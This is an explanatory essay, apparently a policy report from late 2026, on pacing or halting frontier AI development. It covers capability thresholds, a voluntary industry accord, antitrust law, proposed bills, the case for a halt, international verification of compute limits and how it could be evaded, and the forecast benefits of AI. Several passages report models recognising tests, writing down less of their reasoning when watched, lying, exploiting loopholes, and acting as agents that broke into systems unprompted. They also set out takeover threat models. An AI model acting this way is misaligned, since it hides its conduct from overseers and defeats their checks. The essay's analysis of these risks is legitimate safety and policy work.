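The difficulty is measuring capability. OpenAI wants to rely on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, perplexity is

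e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gave the right word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and developers can track it during pretraining, long before anyone uses the model. Amodei has welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

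Perplexity, however, has serious weaknesses as a basis for legal limits. Diario TI reports that Pachocki himself admitted the measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers if one had more training in reasoning and using tools, so a threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss the more dangerous one.

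OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. That is closer to the actual danger, but Altman and Brockman do not say where the threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would let a government agency set thresholds and block models that cross them without adequate safeguards. The agency would need the expertise to judge those safeguards and the independence to refuse some of the world's most valuable companies.

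### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a committee of independent board members makes sure the company fixes any problems.

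The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it "a start". The accord does not create a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Amodei has since argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

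The accord may still do some good. It commits xAI, which received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, to an outside audit. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But a company could follow the whole accord and still develop AI as fast as it can, so the accord is not a form of pacing.

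### Antitrust law

Companies that agreed to slow down together might break American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat some, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output, and that even a compelling safety reason would then probably not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

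Antitrust law has a sensible purpose here, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save a great deal of money at their customers' expense. A court may struggle to tell such a deal from a sincere safety agreement.

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

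Several current and former officials agree with Lehane that companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the official guidance they have in mind covers sharing technical information about cyber threats. It does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. So companies can probably warn one another about a danger, but they take a legal risk if they agree to slow down because of it.

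*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers brought on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The consumers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance, and they cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. An exchange of public statements is not obviously an agreement, and the companies have released several major models since. But even a weak case may make executives more reluctant to discuss pacing with their competitors.

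Legislation would avoid this problem, because companies can obey the same legal limit on the pace of development without having to agree on anything. Embedded evaluators also avoid it, since each company can admit them separately.

### Resistance in Washington

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump answered the September calls for a slowdown by describing an AI takeover as a "hoax" and saying strong regulation could bankrupt the industry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, but members of both parties had already proposed several bills.

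| Proposal | Status in September 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Introduced | Requires audits and lets the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Makes developers keep a way to shut their systems down |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced | Has a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
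| Sanders and Casar's bill | Announced | Permanently bans superintelligence |

The Frontier Act is the closest to Amodei's proposals, since it would also license outside organisations to assess AI companies. But a power to act on an imminent catastrophe is for emergencies, and would not limit the usual pace of development. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections and public concern have made safety legislation more likely. Trump could still veto it, although his recent talk of guardrails makes his position harder to predict.

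### Who would write the rules

Many critics suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that protect them from competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as an example of what economists call raising rivals' costs. Anthropic voluntarily takes on a burden, which becomes an advantage when the state imposes it on companies less able to bear it. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare small start-ups but affect a challenger just as that company began to threaten the leaders.

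The critics got better evidence in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

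In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defending the draft. Cimino said the pacing ideas were too new to include and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law that did not constrain the states. He promised to revise that part of the draft. His explanation is plausible, but Mowshowitz is right to worry about Anthropic opening negotiations with a compromise, because Congress is likely to weaken whatever the industry proposes. The leaked draft was already much weaker than the public essay.

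Self-interest does not make a rule bad, since the same test could protect both the public and Anthropic's market share. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, makes a more basic objection, complaining that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government with that power could use it to punish a company it disliked, and Anthropic is already fighting the administration in court. The leaked draft at least required the government to convince a judge.

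### Whether the measures are strong enough

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar's response to the November essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." In his view, building such a system would be unacceptable even if it arrived more slowly.

Mowshowitz supports much of the plan, including Amodei's insistence that companies remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. But he says Amodei has to assume that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

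This disagreement matters more than the exact length of any wait. If alignment mainly requires careful engineering, 60 to 90 days with each new model might be enough to find and fix its faults. If it requires a scientific discovery that nobody knows how to make, the wait will end whether or not anyone has made it. A capability threshold has no time limit. Applied strictly, it would stop development until the necessary safeguards existed, and pacing would become a halt. OpenAI's leaders accept this in principle, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they do not say who would decide that the safeguards were good enough to continue.

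## The case for stopping until safety is shown

Supporters of a moratorium would halt development now, without waiting for a model to reach a capability threshold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, make the most uncompromising case for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Lawfare quotes their prediction that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

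### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The argument starts from how developers make AI. Engineers set up billions of numbers and a process that adjusts them automatically until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call AI "grown, not crafted". Nobody can read the numbers and tell what goals the model will have. Critics can answer that people safely use many things they don't fully understand, including some medicines, and that researchers can already find some of the features in a model that correspond to particular ideas. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that most of a model's inner workings are still opaque, so nobody can say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. Unlike a medicine,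 a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training will not produce the goals developers intend. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes but produced people who enjoy sweet food and invented calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI might learn to want something that only accompanied good behaviour during training, and pursue it in other ways once it had more options.

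Unlike natural selection, however, developers can choose the training data, test the result and train again, and today's models mostly do what people ask. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect. A theory risks being impossible to refute if bad behaviour counts as proof that a model is misaligned and good behaviour counts as proof that it is hiding something.

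But good behaviour is weak evidence when a model can recognise a test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts, which shows that training is unreliable. For extinction to be near-certain, though, a superintelligence would have to care about nothing people value, or a small error in its goals would have to be as deadly as a large one, and this evidence does not show either.

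Advocates of stopping argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take resources that people need and stop them from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say how it would win, just as a beginner facing a strong chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. Critics reply that even a brilliant mind needs factories, laboratories and time for experiments, and that other AI systems might help people resist. But an AI could copy itself and pay or trick people into doing physical work for it, and AI agents have already broken into companies' systems without anyone asking them to. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under that definition, a superintelligence could win, and the dispute is about whether anyone will soon be able to build one.

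Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive a failure with AGI, so people have to succeed on the first try. Critics expect more warning because AI improves in steps, which lets developers fix one model's faults before they build the next. They add that AI itself may do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that the hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. An early AGI might be unable to solve those problems, and a more capable one might already be misaligned.

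This last step is the most persuasive part of the argument, because methods that work on a system people can switch off may fail on one they can't. Gradual progress would make the last system that can be tested safely more similar to the first dangerous one, but nobody knows how different the two will be.

### The burden of proof

The case for stopping does not require disaster to be nearly certain. Suppose someone gives each of the four claims a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 24 per cent, which is still an enormous risk. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

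On this view, the burden of proof is on the people who want to build superintelligence to show that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

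According to 80,000 Hours, the testers of GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI had borne the burden of proving the model safe, the same finding would have prevented the release.

The statement asks for scientific consensus, which is less than proof, so it avoids the obvious objection that nobody can prove a new technology safe in advance. Drug companies have to provide something similar before they can sell a medicine, but they can test it on a few volunteers first. If superintelligence allows no second try, it has no equivalent of a small trial, and it is unclear what evidence would persuade most scientists. Scher and colleagues suggest a field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years. That record would come from weaker systems, so some doubt would remain.

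Others object to more than the danger of losing control. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* opposes the industry's aim of building machines that can replace all human labour, and questions what it would mean to align them in a world partly ruled by despots. *The perpetual technological cage* explains that its author signed the statement because, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Better alignment would not resolve either objection, which is a reason to require public support as well as safety.

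The statement also leaves a large gap because it covers only superintelligence. A company could respect it and still build AGI. Scher and colleagues would stop development before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system could quickly produce superintelligence.

### A draft agreement between countries

If only the United States stopped, Chinese companies would catch up within months. If only the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025, therefore aims to include every country. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing,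 as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The central rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic. The last column of the table shows how long each amount would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
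| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |
| Above 10^23, for further training of existing models | Banned | More than ten weeks |

These times are calculated from the speed of the chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed perform 1.6 × 10^16 a second, so they would need about a week to perform 10^22. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

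To enforce the limit, governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would have access to the facilities, and moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards.

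The inspectors would then have to make sure that people use the chips to run existing models, which the draft permits, and not to train new ones. They could use cameras, measure power use, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs far more communication between them than running one does. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

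A limit on computation would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that requires 10^24 operations to train today would require fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and someone could then train it in a week on 16 chips without asking permission.

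The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training that evades inspection. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

If a government suspected cheating, it could request an inspection at short notice, and members would protect and reward whistleblowers. Responses to a violation would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with action to disrupt the project. That last step resembles the threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But under the draft agreement, governments would know where the large computing centres were and would have a way to settle disputes before anyone attacked one.

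### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan that relies more on the chips themselves. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Some of these chips might have an approved model built permanently into their circuits.

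Three of the authors, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, wrote in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Scientists could still train models for declared research at a few internationally supervised sites.

The main advantage over the draft agreement is that cheating would become harder with time. Inspectors would no longer have to watch what every chip was doing, because most chips would be unable to do anything forbidden. The draft agreement leaves training chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start training at once.

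The chips are the weak point of the hardwired pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that suitable chips were one to four years away and warned that engineers could easily adapt some existing inference chips for training. Until factories could produce enough suitable chips, the pause would need most of the same inspections as the draft agreement. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that it would also require a thorough census of existing chips. They add that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

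### Whether a country could cheat

Both plans depend on verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines as one party's ability to attest to what another is doing. The supply chain for chips makes this easier. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this with the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a factory for frontier AI chips would now be too large and complex to keep secret.

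*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that chips companies have already sold are harder to track. But Fithian told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that these chips leave long paper trails, since any business that buys $10 million of computers will declare them to save tax. A government hiding its own chips would not have that tax incentive.

A secret project to overtake today's frontier models would need a great many chips. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

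Better algorithms would move a secret project down this scale. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in two years, 1,000 in four and 100 in a little over six. At that rate, a ten-year pause would fail well before it ended. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because researchers could not test their ideas on the largest models, and Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the length of their pause depends on the pace of that progress. Limits on research therefore matter more than they first appear to, but research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

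Many small sites could also work together. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, costing about $50 million in all, could perform 10^24 operations in about a week if they lost no time communicating, though in practice they would lose a lot. The draft agreement forbids linking small clusters in this way, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) returns to the problem of finding people who do it.

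A growing supply of chips also makes a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both sides obey while they keep adding computing power. The longer this goes on, the faster a side that started cheating would pass the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to react. If monitoring costs twice as much as the model's baseline, cooperation is impossible from the start. If it costs half as much, cooperation can last almost 32 months, only about half of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for 2035 to 2040. The draft agreement would let the Executive Council cap chip production, which should help.

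The biggest change since MIRI wrote its draft is that frontier models now do a growing share of AI research. Scher and colleagues assumed that running the models of August 2025 would do little to advance that research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if models became able to automate AI research, a halt would have to control their use as well. Inspectors would therefore have to look at what people ask models to do, or trust software to detect forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be highly confident of compliance only if they monitored nearly all the relevant clusters. A country could also develop better algorithms on a small secret cluster and save the large training run for later. Inference-only chips would not prevent this, since a model running on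 one could still help design better algorithms.

*The Closing Window* rates the release of AI models that can operate on their own as almost impossible for governments to reverse, which supports the argument for stopping early. A halt that began in 2025 would have been easier to check than one that begins in 2027.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Rivals who distrust each other have accepted inspections before, which is evidence against the claim that no great power would tolerate foreign inspectors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with the help of over 1,400 cameras.

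*AI Breakout Time* borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal limited Iran's uranium and equipment so that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, which gave other countries time to respond. Limits on AI chips could serve the same purpose. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but concluded that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI. The Iran deal also collapsed within a few years for political reasons, so governments may not keep to even a well-designed limit.

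The comparison has more serious weaknesses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so an agreement on AI would have to do much better. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not, and algorithms are easier to hide than warheads. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that knowledge cannot be taken back once it has spread, and proposes restricting AI's most dangerous uses rather than trying to stop its development.

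That is a reason to expect any halt to weaken over time, but not to fail at once. A secret algorithm is of limited use without the chips to run it, and inspectors can find the chips.

### Contact between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than a halt. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A series of international meetings on AI took place in the summer of 2026, including a United Nations dialogue for all 193 member states, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart.

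The incident hotline of September 2026 is a more practical form of contact. It can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if AI agents escape across borders. But it does not limit what either country builds or let them check each other's work. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods, which would take years to develop even if both leaders wanted a halt. Trump has talked of "joint guardrails", but this has not yet produced any.

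Holliday told Nautilus that political will might be the hardest part of the hardwired pause. He and his colleagues studied the pause only on the assumption that both countries wanted it. Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include the hotline.

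### Objections to a halt

The most serious drawback of a halt is the loss of lives that better AI might have saved. Supporters reply that people would keep the AI they already have. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and that people have barely begun to use them. The draft agreement would also allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance AI could bring have to avoid the risks first. These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it, because if curing ageing takes AGI, a halt of several decades would delay the cure until it was too late for most people now alive.

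A halt might also never end, because its conditions might never be met. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the ban was still in force almost fifty years later. Some scientific moratoriums have been short, however. Biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and at a meeting in Asilomar, California, the following year they agreed on rules for resuming them.

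Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence can say that if its conditions are never met, the prohibition should stay. But the draft agreement could outlast the danger, because every member of the Executive Council must consent to any permanent change in its rules. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, China or the United States could refuse to lift the limits, perhaps because it expected the other to benefit more. The other country could then withdraw and resume the race, so an agreement like this may be more likely to collapse than to last for ever.

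Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments can shorten a long halt more easily than extend a short one. Exceptions for safety research could let scientists study stronger models during the halt, but the experiments could also reveal how to build more capable AI.

The last objection is that a halt would give states too much power. Governments would keep registers of chips, monitor training and question scientists about their work. There may be only hundreds of key researchers at the leading companies, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Scher and colleagues say penalties for forbidden research may have to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as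 a crime against humanity.

They reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom than a halt, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might dominate everyone else, and as few as one to ten people could have that control. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research. This is a good answer to the claim that any halt leads to tyranny, but it is less reassuring about a halt run by two governments with vetoes, one of which is already authoritarian.

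How intrusive a halt would have to be depends largely on how much computing power the best algorithms need to train a dangerous model. As long as training one takes thousands of expensive chips, inspectors can leave ordinary people alone. If algorithmic research continued until a home computer was enough, governments would have to monitor home computers or give up the halt. Scher and colleagues consider such surveillance morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, and they give this as a reason to restrict the research of a few thousand specialists now.

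## How certain the benefits are, and which of them need AGI

The main reasons to hurry towards AGI are the lives it might save and the wealth it might create. Amodei expects AI to bring cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and also to speed up economic growth greatly, create abundance and revive democracy. He feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

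Some of the promised benefits have already arrived, but the largest are still forecasts.

| Claimed benefit | State in late 2026 | Whether it needs AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to famous mathematical problems | Achieved | No |
| Cheap AI assistance for ordinary people | Achieved | No |
| Quicker design of new drugs | Achieved at some companies | No |
| Drugs that succeed more often in patients | Under way, with mixed evidence | Probably not |
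| Higher productivity across the economy | Under way, small so far | No |
| Cures for most major diseases | Forecast | Uncertain |
| Growth above 10 per cent a year | Forecast | Almost certainly |

### What AI has achieved

The most impressive results are in mathematics. In 2026 AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations for fluid flow. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in Townhall that unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had settled hundreds of open problems.

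AI has also become cheap, and more than a billion people use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, work that costs a dollar today would cost about four cents in three years.

Mathematics is an unusually easy field for AI to succeed in, however, because a computer can check a proof line by line. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper, the limit on growth becomes the cost of having people verify the results. Verifying a new drug, for example, takes years and hundreds of patients.

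### From discovery to cure

Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed biotechnology company, credits AI with finding the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. According to Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, the company took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate drug. Its candidates take 12 to 18 months on average, while the company says traditional methods take two and a half to four years. In an early trial, patients on one dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20.

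The final trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. It will treat 320 patients for a year each and should finish at the end of 2029. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. AI may have saved one to three years early in the drug's development, but this last stage alone will take longer than that.

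AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* describes the three phases of trials that a new drug normally goes through. Phase I tests safety on up to 100 people and takes several months. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work and can take two years. Phase III compares it with the alternatives in up to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. The three phases together take two to seven years, and then a regulator has to review the results. To reach patients by 2036, the end of Amodei's ten years, a cure might have to enter trials by 2029.

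Only about 12 per cent of drug candidates win approval, a rate that has barely changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) quotes the Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt as saying that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

It is not yet clear that drugs from AI companies do better in patients. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 per cent of them passed Phase I, well above the industry average, but only 40 per cent passed Phase II, no better than usual. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives Phase II success rates of 45 per cent for AI companies and 29 per cent for the whole industry, though from limited data. If that advantage is real and nothing else changes,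 the share of candidates approved would rise from 12 to about 19 per cent.

Sources even disagree about whether an AI drug has reached the market. AIAIAI.FYI counted no AI drugs with full US approval as of October 2026. Heffernan points to lirafugratinib, a cancer drug approved in September, whose developer combines machine learning with laboratory experiments. Both can be right because there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as an AI drug.

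AI might also improve the trials themselves. KSL describes a start-up, BioinvestGPT, that simulates how patients will respond to a drug and correctly predicted five of six recent trial results. Six trials is a small sample, and regulators still require tests on people. But the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, so even a moderately good way of predicting failures would be valuable. Investors have instead put most of their money into designing molecules, which AI already does best.

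### What the economic statistics show

Companies also take time to change how they work. In the third quarter of 2026, Americans produced 2.1 per cent more per hour than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Carollo and colleagues think most of this improvement began before generative AI. They find that most firms use AI little or not at all and that it has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, but they expect large effects eventually. The clearest early sign of an effect is in the information sector, where the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) found productivity growing much faster than usual.

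Economic growth is a less reliable sign, because building a data centre adds to national output whether or not the AI it runs turns out to be useful. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter, and Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of this to a boom in AI investment. Spending on information-processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 per cent.

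### Modest or explosive growth

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize that year, estimated that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66 per cent over ten years. By productivity he meant total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows how he reached the figure. AI could affect tasks worth 20 per cent of the economy, companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those, each automated task would cost 27 per cent less, and labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value:

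0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66 per cent

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a figure ten times as high. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, applies a similar method to three scenarios but doesn't give the likelihood of each. The table shows the paper's cost savings as percentages, converted from logarithms.

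| Forecast | Work AI could affect | Share of it that AI takes on | Saving per task | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in six years |

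Acemoglu has barely changed his mind. In June 2026 Lichtenberg (2026) reported his estimate as 0.55 per cent. In an essay the following month, summarised by Inc. Russia, Acemoglu admitted that models had improved faster than he expected, but said that few applications were ready for companies to use. He compared AI with electricity, which had reached only half of factories and homes in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first central power stations. He also said that he still has to reread every email he dictates, even with software said to be 99 per cent accurate, because the remaining 1 per cent can change the meaning.

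His forecast is a reasonable warning about how slowly companies adopt new tools, but it is weak evidence about cures. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* notes that the calculation leaves out scientific uses such as predicting protein shapes. The forecast also assumes that AI will automate only fairly simple office work, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if AGI arrived.

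At the other extreme, Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more (both quoted in Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to "weak links", the tasks that AI cannot speed up and that hold back everything else.

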